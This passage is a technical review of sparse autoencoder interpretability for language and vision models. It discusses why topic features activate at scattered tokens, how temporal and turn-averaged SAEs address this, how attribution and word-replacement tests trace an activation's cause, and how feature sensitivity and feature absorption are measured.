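Here z_t is the list of all feature activations at token t, and R is the penalty for that list. Because the prior splits into a separate factor for each token, it treats activations at different tokens as independent. Under this prior, whether a shipping feature is active at one token does not change the probability that it is active at the next. The paper proves this for ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs.

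The proof concerns the SAE's assumptions and doesn't show that its features will flicker. Attention has already brought context into each hidden state, so a strong topic signal can keep a feature active for a whole passage. The assumption matters most when that signal is borderline. An SAE that took the neighbouring words into account could activate the shipping feature at "unload" because it was active at "crews" and "grain".

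To show that the assumption is wrong for language models, the researchers tried to express each hidden state as a combination of earlier ones. A context of 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance. This is strong evidence of overlap, but it doesn't show how well the context predicts the next hidden state, because finding the best combination requires already knowing that state. Some of the variance would also be captured by chance, since hidden states in Gemma 2 2B, one of the two models, have 2,304 dimensions, and even 500 unrelated vectors would capture about 22% of the variance if it were spread evenly.

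The prior is also the same at every position, which assumes that hidden states late in a text need about as many features as early ones. But the researchers found that hidden states vary in more independent ways as a text goes on. This growth disappeared when they shuffled the positions within each text.

They then prove that a budget that is too small forces an SAE to switch features. Suppose the hidden states near some point vary in three independent ways, but the SAE can use only two features at a time. If the same two features were active at all of these points, the reconstructions would lie on a plane and miss the third kind of variation. To keep the error low, the SAE has to use different features for some points that are very close together. On a map, the shipping feature could then switch off between two words whose hidden states are nearly the same. The theorem doesn't establish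 how often this happens between successive words in real text, or which words lose their colour.

### Separating what is predictable from what is new

*Priors in Time* proposes a remedy, Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each hidden state into two parts. An attention layer builds the predictable part from earlier hidden states, and an ordinary sparse encoder handles the remainder, which the paper calls novel. Only the novel part has a sparsity limit, so once a passage is clearly about shipping, the predictable part can represent that topic at every word without counting toward the limit.

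The researchers tested this on 50 short stories that GPT-5 wrote with clear breaks between events. The predictable activations were much more similar for two tokens from the same event than for two from different events. Ordinary SAE activations had low similarity in both cases. When they grouped the tokens of another story by SAE activations, the groups mostly collected repeats of the same word, such as "and".

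Some of the smoothness is built in, because neighbouring tokens draw on nearly the same earlier hidden states. Ordinary SAEs also capture some of the slowly changing information. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, their activations scored 0.35 to 0.37 against the slowly changing part of the hidden states and 0.54 against the fast part. The predictable activations scored 0.75 against the slow part and 0.18 against the fast part. These figures don't fit the paper's statement that ordinary SAEs resemble only the fast part.

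The split is also less one-sided than the 80% figure suggests. A version that had to rebuild hidden states from the predictable part alone explained 29% to 40% of the variance, depending on the type of text, compared with 71% to 79% for the TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. Another limitation for someone reading maps is that the paper shows conventional feature pages only for the novel part, not for the predictable part, which now holds the topic information. The pages it does show look much like ordinary ones, with labels such as "Optimism" and "University".

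### Training features to stay active

Temporal SAEs, which Bhalla and colleagues developed, keep the ordinary encoder and change the training. They reserve 20% of the features for high-level content and add a cost when these features differ between neighbouring tokens:

`−log( exp(s(z_t, z_{t−1})) / Σ_j exp(s(z_t, z_{t−1}^(j))) )`

Here z_t lists the high-level activations at token t, and s is the cosine similarity, which is 0 if two tokens have no active features in common and 1 if their activations are proportional. The sum over j includes the true neighbour and tokens from other texts in the batch. Suppose there is just one other text, with a similarity of 0.1. If the true neighbour has a similarity of 0.9, the loss is 0.37. If different high-level features are active at the true neighbour, so that its similarity is also only 0.1, the loss rises to 0.69.

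The other texts are there to stop the SAE from keeping the same features active everywhere. When Bhalla and colleagues instead used a plain penalty on differences between neighbouring tokens in Pythia-160M, simple classifiers trained on five features became 7 percentage points worse at identifying a question's subject and 10 points worse at identifying which question a token came from.

The measure of flicker was each feature's largest jump between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the hidden state. In Gemma 2 2B, this averaged 0.10 for the Temporal SAE's high-level features and 0.15 for the corresponding group in a Matryoshka SAE, which also trains a subset of features to rebuild the hidden state on their own but doesn't penalise differences between neighbouring tokens. The remaining features averaged 0.15 in the Temporal SAE and 0.12 in the Matryoshka SAE. Across all features,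 the averages were 0.13 and 0.14 respectively. The Temporal SAE's penalty therefore seems to have separated features into steady and flickering ones more than it reduced flicker overall.

The steadier features carried more information about topics. The researchers joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an encyclopedia article about *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question into one text. The Temporal SAE's eight most active features mostly switched on and off at the boundaries between these passages, while those of the ordinary SAEs fluctuated or stayed active throughout. But the Temporal SAE's features were no easier to label. When Llama 3.3 70B tried to sort examples using automatic labels, the average score on Gemma was 0.83 for the Temporal SAE and both comparison SAEs. On Pythia, the Temporal SAE scored 0.81, slightly below the others.

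The Temporal SAE compares neighbouring tokens only during training. When it produces a map, its encoder receives one hidden state at a time, so it can't keep a feature active by copying the previous activation. If a topic feature is active at "overnight", the information that activated it must be in that word's hidden state. In the joined text, some features stayed active into later, unrelated passages, which Bhalla and colleagues take as a sign that the model had carried the earlier context forward.

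Steady activations don't necessarily reflect meaning. *Priors in Time* and Temporal SAEs rest on different assumptions, and according to the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), neither assumption reliably identifies meaning. A repeated word can make a feature look steady, and an important contrast can be predictable from context.

### One activation for a whole answer

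Der and colleagues avoid the flicker by averaging all the hidden states in one turn of a conversation and encoding the average with the SAE, which produces one list of activations for the entire answer. In the port example, the topic signal averages 1.075 over the four words, below its peak of 1.4, but averaging shrinks local signals much more. A signal of 4 at one word in a 100-word answer adds only 0.04 to the average, so features for single words no longer outrank the topic feature.

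The clearest example is an answer to a digit puzzle, in which the model gave 95 instead of 88 as the largest number under 100 written without a 9. The 128 strongest turn-averaged features included one for incorrect answers to puzzles about excluded digits and another for confidently stated numerical errors. When activations were summed over the answer, the ordinary SAE's strongest features concerned digits and numerical reasoning, and none indicated that the answer was wrong.

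Der and colleagues chose this example by hand from 316,000 answers because it showed the contrast well. The feature's label may also be too strong. The feature's top examples include the statement that 4449 is the highest number below 5555 without a 5, when the correct answer is 4999. If models usually get such puzzles wrong, a feature that recognizes the puzzle would also have mostly wrong answers as its top examples. Replacing "95" with "88" and checking whether the activation falls would help to show whether the feature responds to wrong answers or to the puzzle itself.

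The ordinary SAE's feature for prepositions in made-up accounts shows that it could also represent false statements. A third, nested SAE had a feature for incorrect puzzle answers even though it encoded the answer token by token. Its training required half of its features to reconstruct the turn's average. So the information that led to the "incorrect" label was available in individual hidden states, and the ordinary SAE either had no feature for it or had one that did not rank highly here.

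For a broader comparison, Der and colleagues had Claude write a structured summary of each of 2,000 answers, covering 24 aspects such as topic, tone and certainty. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged which of two lists of feature labels described the answer more completely. A second test measured how similar the labels were to the summary, without a judge. In a third, Sonnet 4.6 used the labels to pick the matching answer from ten texts.

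| Features | Wins for completeness | Similarity to the summary | Right text picked from ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 87.9% | 0.663 | 73.9% |
| Ordinary, ranked by highest activation | 67.0% | 0.617 | 95.0% |
| Ordinary, ranked by summed activation | 60.2% | 0.647 | 87.0% |
| Nested, ranked by summed activation | 31.5% | 0.658 | 70.6% |

Turn-averaged features described the answers most completely, while ordinary features were better for telling them apart. This makes sense because a rare word can identify an answer without revealing much about its topic or tone. The completeness results depend on how the judge is set up. When Sonnet was the judge and the start of its reply was written for it, a common way to control the output format, turn-averaged features won 49.1% of comparisons, no better than chance. In three other judge setups, they won between 62.7% and 83.1%.

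The labelling procedure may also have favoured the turn-averaged features. Claude labelled these from whole answers and the ordinary features from individual highlighted tokens. A label based on a whole answer is more likely to resemble a summary of that answer, whatever the feature represents.

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested averaging on ordinary text with a stricter definition of a high-level feature. They trained each SAE on the same billion tokens from The Pile, using hidden states from Qwen3.5-9B-Base. For each of 1,000 randomly chosen features, they ran a blind test on ten strong examples from different documents. To pass, a feature needed at least six examples that shared a concept no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. Of the features trained on averages over 32 to 512 tokens, 34.8% passed, compared with 17.2% for an ordinary BatchTopK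 SAE.

They also looked for passages in which a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. Words like "wait" often mark such a change, but not always, as in "Please wait by the entrance." After the researchers removed the cue words, the SAE trained on averages still detected 66% of the changes, while the ordinary and Temporal SAEs detected less than 5%. The Temporal SAE's poor result suggests that keeping features steady from one token to the next isn't enough to make them independent of particular words.

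Averaging a feature's activation over a turn removes the positional information that makes an activation map useful, because every word gets the same colour. The map can show that an answer is enthusiastic, but not which phrase makes it so.

### Does the model keep the information at those words?

The scattered positions may still be meaningful. Der and colleagues cite a study that found the hidden state at a sentence's full stop contained summary information about the sentence that other positions did not contain. Another found that models gather information about a person or place at the last token of a multi-token name. A topic feature that highlights full stops could therefore mark where the model has stored a summary for later use. If so, an SAE that spreads the activation evenly over the passage would hide where that summary is stored.

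Many of these features favour punctuation, perhaps because the model stores topic and tone information there. But competition for the SAE's fixed budget would have the same effect if punctuation has fewer strong features of its own. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to measure the topic signal at the unhighlighted words. If it is nearly as strong there as at the highlighted words, the SAE's threshold or budget is probably responsible for the gaps. If it is close to its usual level in unrelated text, the model has probably concentrated the information at the highlighted words.

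Another test would recompute the activations with a weaker penalty while keeping the model and the feature's direction fixed. The direction needs to stay fixed because a newly trained SAE might learn a different feature. In the port example, lowering λ from 2 to 1 turns all four words orange. If the model had stored the topic only at "crews" and "grain", the other two words would stay white.

Both tests show where the information is present, but the model may not use it in all those places. To find out where it does, researchers could remove the topic signal from the highlighted words and, in a separate run, remove the same total amount from unhighlighted words. If the first removal affects later predictions much more, the model relies more on the signal at the highlighted words. The signal may be present at every word while later layers use it mainly at full stops, in which case both explanations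 would be partly right. The survey also recommends that such experiments vary continuity of meaning, repetition of words and new information separately, since these usually occur together in natural text.

The evidence so far suggests that topic features activate at scattered words mainly because of the SAE. Temporal SAEs recover topics from single hidden states at many successive words, which would be difficult if the model stored the information at only a few of them. But temporal SAEs learn different features from ordinary SAEs, so this doesn't show that any particular ordinary SAE feature has a signal at its unhighlighted words. For features that consistently highlight punctuation, it remains a serious possibility that the model stores the information only there.

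Pages for topic and tone features could handle scattered activations better by offering to rank texts by summed activation. Feature pages usually rank by the single highest activation, which puts a text with one strong highlight above a text with fifty weaker ones. Der and colleagues tried both methods for choosing an ordinary SAE's main features in a given answer and found, by inspection, that summed activations captured high-level characteristics far more reliably. Dividing the sum by the length of the text would keep long documents from automatically coming first.

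## When the highlighted word is not what caused the activation

If a shipping feature is active at a comma, something else in the text probably caused the activation. To find out which parts of the input are responsible, researchers have to trace the activation back by calculation or change the input and see how the activation changes.

### A despair feature on a patch of floor

The clearest published case comes from an image model. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) trained SAEs on a version of CLIP, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. One feature seemed to represent despair, but in one picture it activated most strongly on a patch of floor in the background. The researchers traced that activation back to some spilled pills in the picture.

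Attention carries information between patches, so a feature can activate on one patch because of what is in another. In CLIP's image model, any patch can influence any other, but in a language model that generates text, only the highlighted token and those before it can have caused the activation.

The tracing method takes the feature's activation at the floor patch and divides it among the values that produced it. It repeats this division backwards through the SAE encoder and then each layer of the model, until the shares reach the input patches. This produces a second heat map, in which colour shows how much each patch contributed to that single activation.

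Han and colleagues checked these maps with an insertion test. They began with a blank image, added patches from the original in order of importance, and measured how quickly the feature's activation returned. In the despair picture, ranking patches by activation would put the floor first, while ranking them by attribution would put the pills first. Across the layers they tested, the attribution order recovered the activation much better, and it helped a little even for features whose highlights were already in the right place.

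Images with only a few patches on a blank background are unlike the model's training images, so the size of the advantage may differ on ordinary images. The test also compares two patch orders without showing that the first few patches are the whole cause. According to Han and colleagues, the despair feature is active only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face, so the label "pills" would also be wrong, though less so than "floor".

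Han and colleagues checked the first 100 features in each layer by hand and found that the strongest patches matched the attribution for most of them. Before layer 9 there were few mismatches, all in features active only at the class token, an extra position that does not correspond to any part of the image. The share of mismatches peaked at about 14% in layer 22, with features for concepts such as "knight in armour" and "three". Han and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of count is subjective. The first 100 features may also be unusual, because they come from a Matryoshka SAE, whose earliest features tend to be broader than the rest.

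Even when a highlight marks the right location, it may not show which property of that location the feature represents. *From Activation to Intervention* shows two features of an image model that highlight nearly the same regions of the same images. When the researchers altered each feature and converted the result back into an image, one changed whether a pattern was present and the other changed how dense it was.

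### Tracing an activation back to earlier words

In a language model, information moves between tokens through attention heads, so the smallest useful calculation concerns a single head. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) gives the formula for features of transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict the output of one step of the model from its input. The contribution of an earlier token s to a feature's activation at token t is

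`A(t, s) · (w · W x_s)`

Here A(t, s) is the share of its attention that the head at t gives to s, x_s is the hidden state at s, W is the matrix that determines what the head copies, and w holds the feature's encoder weights. Suppose a head at "change" gives 60% of its attention to "climate", and the information copied from "climate" would add 5 to the feature's sum at full attention. "Climate" then contributes 0.6 × 5 = 3 through this head.

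*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* includes a similar calculation on its feature pages, so a reader can compare where a feature is active with where its input came from. One feature, described as "16 came before, add 1", promotes "17" after "suspects, aged 16 to". A highlight on "to" would be hard to explain without seeing where the feature's input came from.

Information can also pass through several layers and several intermediate words. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, handle this by splitting every hidden state into one part per input token. At the start, the hidden state at "change" belongs entirely to "change". Each attention layer then mixes the parts in the same proportions as it mixes the full hidden states. Between attention layers, neurons process each position separately, and the method divides each neuron's output among the parts according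 to how well they match what the neuron responds to. The parts always add up to the real hidden state, so its projection onto a direction v is also a sum over tokens:

`v · x_i = Σ_m v · x_i^(m)`

where x_i^(m) is the part of the hidden state at token i that came from token m.

They tried this on Llama 3.1 8B with a passage about "the relationship between climate change and urban planning" that later mentions "environmental considerations". A feature in layer 31, labeled "climate change and its associated impacts", was active at the three words below.

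| Highlighted word | Activation | Contribution of "climate" | Contribution of the highlighted word |
|---|---|---|---|
| climate | 35.3 | 26.9 | 26.9 |
| change | 15.7 | 16.5 | 0.6 |
| environmental | 7.5 | 9.4 | −0.7 |

At the two later words, "climate" contributes more than the total activation because some other contributions are negative. By this calculation, the activation on "environmental" came from "climate", 21 tokens earlier, but someone looking at the map might take it as evidence that the feature covers environmental topics in general.

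In another of their examples, the activation came more evenly from the highlighted word and an earlier one. A feature for economic topics had an activation of 15.1 at "economic", of which 5.9 came from "economics" near the start of the passage and 4.9 from "economic" itself. The feature was still active two tokens later, at "and", where most of its activation came from the same two words.

Hong and colleagues chose these case studies to illustrate the method, so the cases don't show how common such displacement is. In the climate passage, the strongest highlight was on the right word, so a reader who looked only at that highlight would have reached the same conclusion as the calculation. Only the weaker highlights would have been misleading.

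The individual contributions are less certain than their exact sum suggests. The method keeps the model's attention fixed, so a word gets no credit for directing attention. "Change" contributes only 0.6 of its own activation, but it may be why its position attended to "climate" at all. The choice of rule for dividing a neuron's output also affects which words look responsible. Hong and colleagues compared three rules on a set of factual questions by hiding the highest-scoring tokens and measuring how far the probability of the correct answer fell. With the top 10% of tokens hidden, the drop was 81% for the rule they adopted and 65% and 59% for the alternatives.

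Other methods use gradients, which measure how a tiny change in the input would change the output. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026) multiplies the sensitivity of each feature to the hidden state by the sensitivity of the hidden state to the input tokens. This is easy to compute, but the effect of a tiny change may be a poor guide to the effect of removing a word.

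Hong and colleagues also ran a larger experiment that directly compared the tokens where a signal appears with the tokens that cause it. They used directions from classifiers that detect untruthful text, rather than SAE features. Placing a false statement before a factual question reduced the accuracy of Llama 2 7B Chat from 58% to 10%. Masking the tokens whose own hidden states looked untruthful raised accuracy to 26%, while masking the same number of tokens that had contributed most to the untruthful signal raised it to 43%. Across six models and two sets of questions, the second method did better in 10 of 12 comparisons. The exceptions were two Qwen models on multiple-choice questions. Tracing the signal back is therefore usually the better way to find the words that reduce accuracy.

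### Highlights on "is" and "the"

Highlights on function words such as "is" and "the" are especially hard to interpret. Slow features often activate on conjunctions and punctuation when the relevant content came earlier. In other cases, the word that best describes the feature comes after the highlighted one.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, describe a transcoder feature in Gemma 2 2B that is active at "is" in "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". From this prompt alone, the feature could detect the word "is", respond to something about this context, or promote whatever the model is about to output. They therefore ran the model on five related prompts. In one of them, which defines a capital as the primary city "serving as the seat of government", the feature was active at these words:

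| Highlighted word | Next word | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| as | the | 17.0 |
| the | seat | 20.9 |
| is | the | 29.9 |
| the | capital | 62.9 |

In one example, the feature named Say "capital" activates most strongly before the word "capital" appears, so that word can't have caused the activation. The name describes what the feature seems to promote. The cause must lie in the earlier words, perhaps "primary city" and "seat of government", which make "capital" a likely continuation.

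Birardi and Paulo automated this kind of naming. If a feature peaks on a function word, their program searches for a content word up to seven tokens away, going forward from an article and backward from a possessive "'s". Features in the later half of the model that peak on function words in predictable positions get names like Say "capital".

The rule is sensible, but the example fits it less well than Birardi and Paulo suggest. Only one of the four highlighted words in the table comes immediately before "capital", though they write that the highlighted words consistently do. In another prompt, the feature's activation reaches 26.3 at "is", just before "Austin". The description "places where the model might say 'capital'" would cover more of these cases than "the word before 'capital'".

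To test their labels, they turned off the features for one US state and amplified those for another. The model then gave the intended capital in 73% of 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7% when they used the same number of random features from the same layers. The success rate was lower for company founders (42%) and painters (19%). The labels clearly capture something about the output, but the results provide little evidence about the function-word labels in particular, because the groups also contained features that peak on content words and each pair counted as a success if any of several combinations worked.

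### How often the highlighted word is enough

The highlighted word is often what activated the feature. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) tested a widely used SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small by giving the model single tokens without context. Of the SAE's features, 76% were active for at least one token. For those features, the test correctly predicted the strongest token in 39% of cases and at least one activating token in 66%.

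One reason is that a hidden state usually stays close to what its last few tokens would produce alone. When Dooms and Wilhelm cut texts down to the last three tokens, the final hidden state in GPT-2 small remained similar to the original in every layer. To test individual features, they took the text with the highest activation and kept only the last token, then the last two, and so on, until the activation came within 90% of its maximum. Features in layer 10 tended to need more tokens than those in layer 5.

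Even when a feature responds to a short run of tokens, the highlight can fall on the wrong word. Among the first 21 features that Dooms and Wilhelm examined by hand, one is active on the token after "sorry" or "apologize". Its map would highlight words such as "for", "but" and "to", each one token after the cause, though the cause would be visible even in a short excerpt. The harder cases are a minority of features that did not respond to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm found that these features tended to have more interesting meanings, so treating the highlighted word as the cause may be least reliable for the features that researchers most want to understand.

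One proposed explanation for why SAEs learn so many single-word features is that common words dominate the training data. The proposed remedy is to give the SAE a separate table with one vector per token, so that its features don't have to represent the token itself. In the resulting SAEs, fewer than 5% of features responded to any single token. Context should therefore matter much more in their activation maps.

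Results on a newer model also favour the plain reading. Liu and colleagues ran their labelling agent on 100 features from five layers of Gemma 2 2B, starting with the same kind of single-token scan. The agent requested further scans for only five features. All five were among the 20 from layer 18, and one was the feature that needs "Despite" before "soundness". But the agent could stop at single-token evidence even when examples in real text would have been more informative. Its final labels scored 88.5 out of 100 when it started from the scan and 91.4 when it started from those examples.

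Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, looked for single-token features, which respond to one word and little else. They found only 364 among 294,912 features in GPT-2 small, 91% of them in the first layer. This seems to contradict the figures above, but the two tests look for different things. A port feature active at "Rotterdam", "Hamburg" and "Singapore", each without any context, would pass Dooms and Wilhelm's test and fail this one. The definition is also so strict that just allowing fragments of words raises the count to 4,227. Cho and colleagues found far fewer such features in SAEs for Llama, though they attribute part of that gap to a conversion that changed the activations their test relies on.

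Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest insertion test on language models in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features that best separated step-by-step reasoning from ordinary web text. They then found the tokens at which each feature was most active and inserted a few of them into text without reasoning.

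When Ma and colleagues inserted highlighted words into text, between 45% and 90% of the features in each combination became significantly more active, by at least 0.2 standard deviations, which is a small effect. For the three main models, between 23% and 66% of features showed a large effect, of at least 0.8 standard deviations. These figures use the best of several insertion methods, some of which also added short phrases or the words that usually come before the token, so they overstate how often the highlighted word alone is enough. Ma and colleagues also recorded only the highest activation anywhere in the text, which doesn't show whether it fell on the inserted word.

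The highlighted words did trigger many of these features, but the features were wrongly labeled "reasoning". The features that did not respond to inserted tokens were no better evidence of reasoning. Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, to look for counterexamples to 248 of them, and it found text without reasoning that activated them. Many responded to opening phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given", which a few separate tokens could not reproduce.

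### Replacing one word at a time

Replacing an earlier word can show whether it affects the activation in a particular sentence. Suppose a feature has an activation of 3.0 at "change" in "Today's talk is about climate change", and replacing "climate" with "menu" lowers it to 0.3. The highlighted word is the same in both versions, so it can't explain the difference. In this sentence, 90% of the activation depends on having "climate" instead of "menu".

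The drop doesn't show that "change" is irrelevant. To find out, we also have to replace the highlighted word. The table gives two possible sets of results, with the activation measured at the second word of each phrase.

| Phrase | If "climate" is enough | If the feature needs both words |
|---|---|---|
| climate change | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| menu change | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| climate policy | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| menu policy | 0.1 | 0.1 |

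In the first case, almost any word after "climate" would be highlighted, whether or not it was "change". In the second, the feature responds to the phrase. If the two words acted separately, the activation on "climate change" would be 0.4, which is the 0.1 for "menu policy" plus 0.1 for "climate" and 0.2 for "change". The other 2.6 comes from the combination. An attribution method that gives every word a share has to divide this 2.6 between the two words, and no division is uniquely correct. "Despite soundness" is a real example of this, since neither word activates the feature alone.

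An unnatural replacement can exaggerate the drop. In "Glaciologists have long warned about menu change", the model may process "change" differently because the sentence is strange, not because "climate" is missing. An opening that suits both the original word and its replacement, as in the sentence about the talk, helps avoid this. The text after "change" can stay the same, even if it no longer makes sense.

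The result also depends on the replacement. If "weather change" gives 1.9, the drop from "climate" is only 1.1, and the feature probably also responds to related words. Several replacements, some related and some not, are much more informative than one. Each replacement should have the same number of tokens as the original word, so the rest of the sentence doesn't shift position.

The feature's threshold can distort the percentages. With an encoder bias of −1, activations of 3.0 and 0.3 correspond to sums of 4.0 and 1.3 before the bias, so a 90% drop in activation is only a 68% drop in the underlying sum. In an SAE that keeps a fixed number of features per token, "menu" might also activate features that displace this one at "change", so a modest drop would become a drop to zero. Comparing the sums before any cut-off avoids both problems.

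A replacement test can also miss a real cause if the text contains another word that has the same effect. In "Global warming and climate change", replacing "climate" might lower the activation at "change" only from 3.0 to 2.6, because "warming" is enough to keep the feature active. Replacing only "warming" might lower it to 2.8. Each word would seem unimportant, but replacing both might lower the activation to 0.3. Testing related words together as well as separately can reveal such causes.

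Replacement tests could also check calculated attributions. In the Llama passage, "climate" has a calculated contribution of 16.5 to an activation of 15.7 at "change". If that figure is right and an unrelated replacement word contributes nothing, replacing "climate" should turn the feature off at "change". A substantial remaining activation would mean either that the calculation overstated the contribution of "climate" or that the other words contributed more once "climate" was gone.

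## When a feature does not activate on text that fits its label

A feature's page shows only text in which the feature was active, so a page for a watermelon feature can show hundreds of highlighted mentions of watermelons and none of the mentions that the feature missed. Suppose a dataset mentions watermelons 1,000 times. A feature that is active at all 1,000 mentions and one that is active at only 200 could have the same top examples. Adding excerpts with weaker activations doesn't help, because the missed mentions have an activation of zero. The second feature would have a lower density, but readers can't infer from this that it missed mentions unless they know how often the dataset mentions watermelons.

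Scores for automatic labels aren't much better at revealing missed cases. Scoring usually includes texts on which the feature was inactive, but a text picked at random from those will rarely mention a watermelon. Measuring sensitivity requires finding or writing texts that fit the label and checking whether the feature is active on them.

### Testing features on newly written text

Claire Tian, Katherine Tian and Nathan Hu built such a test in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (September 2025). They gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 short excerpts in which the feature was active, with the active tokens marked, and it wrote ten new texts that shared whatever the excerpts had in common. They left out the feature's label because text written from a bad label may fail to activate a feature that has nothing wrong with it. When they added an automatic label to the prompt, the new texts activated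 the feature less often, apparently because some labels were too general.

For a watermelon feature, the excerpts mention the price of a Densuke watermelon, Oklahoma's choice of state vegetable and a record for eating 9.1 pounds of watermelon in one sitting. The new texts include a sorbet recipe, a craving during pregnancy and an eating contest at a birthday party. Sensitivity is the share of new texts on which the feature is active, so a feature active on nine of ten new texts has a sensitivity of 0.9.

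The main test used an SAE from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, with about a million features, for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The researchers sampled 10,000 features and kept the 2,061 that passed two filters. A feature had to activate on at least 15 excerpts in 2 million tokens of text, and it had to stay active on at least 90% of its excerpts after the researchers cut them to ten tokens on either side of the active token. The second filter removes features whose trigger lies outside the shortened excerpt, since the new texts would probably lack it too.

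Most of the 2,061 features had high sensitivity, but the scores ranged from 0 to 1. Among the 1,347 features with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or lower and 23 had 0.2 or lower. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.24. Sensitivity was almost uncorrelated with how often a feature was active (−0.06) or how closely its direction resembled another feature's (0.06). Most features with high sensitivity and a low interpretability score looked interpretable on inspection, so their automatic scores were probably too low.

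Ten texts give only a rough estimate of a feature's sensitivity. If the texts are independent, a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.7 would score 0.5 or lower about 15% of the time, so some of the 82 features may be more sensitive than they scored. Chance is unlikely to explain the scores of the 23, because the same feature would score 0.2 or lower only about once in 600 tests.

The paper concludes that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity, although 6% is a small share to describe as many. But the filters had already removed four in five of the sampled features, and those may well have had lower sensitivity. In a second set of 112 smaller SAEs, the filter on shortened excerpts removed about 36% of features and, by the paper's figures, raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98.

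### Did the new texts really fit?

To check the new texts, annotators compared 102 texts with a feature's real excerpts, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the 62 texts that had failed to activate the feature as "indistinguishable" from the excerpts, compared with 83% of the 24 texts that did activate it. They rated only one of the 62 as unrelated. They rated all 16 texts written for a different feature as unrelated or weakly related. At least one annotator was also an author of the paper, which matters less because the test was blind.

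GPT-4.1 mini wasn't simply copying the excerpts either. A new text and an excerpt shared a run of five or more tokens in 3.1% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for pairs of excerpts from the same feature.

A person's label for these features would therefore fit most of the failed texts. But the texts may still have lacked what the features respond to, because a feature can depend on something people don't notice.

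One possible reason for the failures was the target word's position. If a text opens with "watermelon", the feature has no earlier words to respond to. Tian, Tian and Hu could check this because GPT-4.1 mini had marked where it expected the feature to be active. The target token came first in 1.5% of the new texts and had five or fewer tokens before it in about 30%. Most of these texts still activated the feature, although failures were more common among them. Position may matter more for the least sensitive features. Eight features had a sensitivity of zero despite interpretability scores above 0.9, and three of them may have failed because the new texts began with the target words.

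### Larger SAEs miss more

Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. Sensitivity was still lower in the larger SAEs after the researchers adjusted for how often features were active. Among SAEs of the same size, those with more active features per token had higher sensitivity.

Sensitivity also declined with size among the smaller SAEs, which covered seven designs and two models. The true decline may be steeper than measured, because the filters removed 51% of the sampled features from the 65,000-feature SAEs and 79% from the largest SAEs.

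Training a larger SAE may not solve this problem. A larger SAE has room for more specific features, and these can activate in place of the general ones on some of the text that fits the general labels.

### Why "short" stays white

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption and studied it with spelling, which has unambiguous answers. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" after a few solved examples. They also trained a probe for each letter to detect, from the hidden state at a word, whether the word began with that letter, and looked for SAE features that did the same.

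In one Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3, feature 6510 seemed to represent "starts with S". It activated on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the model could name that word's first letter. Feature 1085 activated on "short" and variants such as "SHORT".

Feature 1085 also carried the information about the letter. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it was about five times as active, so it added roughly as much of the S direction to the hidden state. Chanin and colleagues found that ablating feature 1085 at "short" reduced the model's preference for S far more than ablating any other feature. The large effect disappeared when they first removed the S component from feature 1085's direction.

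On a map of feature 6510 alone, the white "short" is therefore as misleading as the gaps in the Arabic script feature.

Absorption happens because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have directions of length 1 at right angles, and the hidden state at "short" is the sum of the two. For comparison, suppose "sun" has only the S direction. The SAE can rebuild both words perfectly in two ways:

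| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the "short" feature | short | short + S |
| Active at "sun" | S feature | S feature |
| Active at "short" | S feature and "short" feature | "short" feature only |
| Penalty at "sun" | 1 | 1 |
| Penalty at "short" | 2 | 1.41 |

The last penalty is 1.41 because the combined direction has length √2. The encoder can turn the S feature off at "short" simply by subtracting the "short" direction from the S feature's weights. The sum is then 1 − 1 = 0 at "short" and still 1 at "sun". Both solutions have the same reconstruction error, so training favours the one with the lower penalty. Training similarly favours absorption in an SAE that allows a fixed number of active features, because absorption frees a place for another feature.

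Absorption can also occur without a language model. Chanin and colleagues trained a four-feature SAE on artificial data built from four known directions. When the directions appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one direction appeared only together with another, the SAE's feature for the narrower direction absorbed the broader one.

Absorption can also be partial. In another run, where the broader direction varied in strength, its feature had an activation of 1 when the direction appeared alone at full strength, 0.22 when the narrower direction appeared too, and 0 when the broader direction's strength also dropped to 0.75. On a real map, then, absorption may explain a pale word as well as a white one.

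### How often absorption happens

The original metric counts a word as absorbed if it passes three tests. The probe identifies the first letter correctly, all the SAE's main features for that letter are inactive, and ablation points to one other feature as responsible. That feature's direction must have a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's, and its effect on the model's preference for the right letter must exceed the next largest by at least 1.0. Then

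`absorption rate = absorbed words / words the probe classifies correctly`

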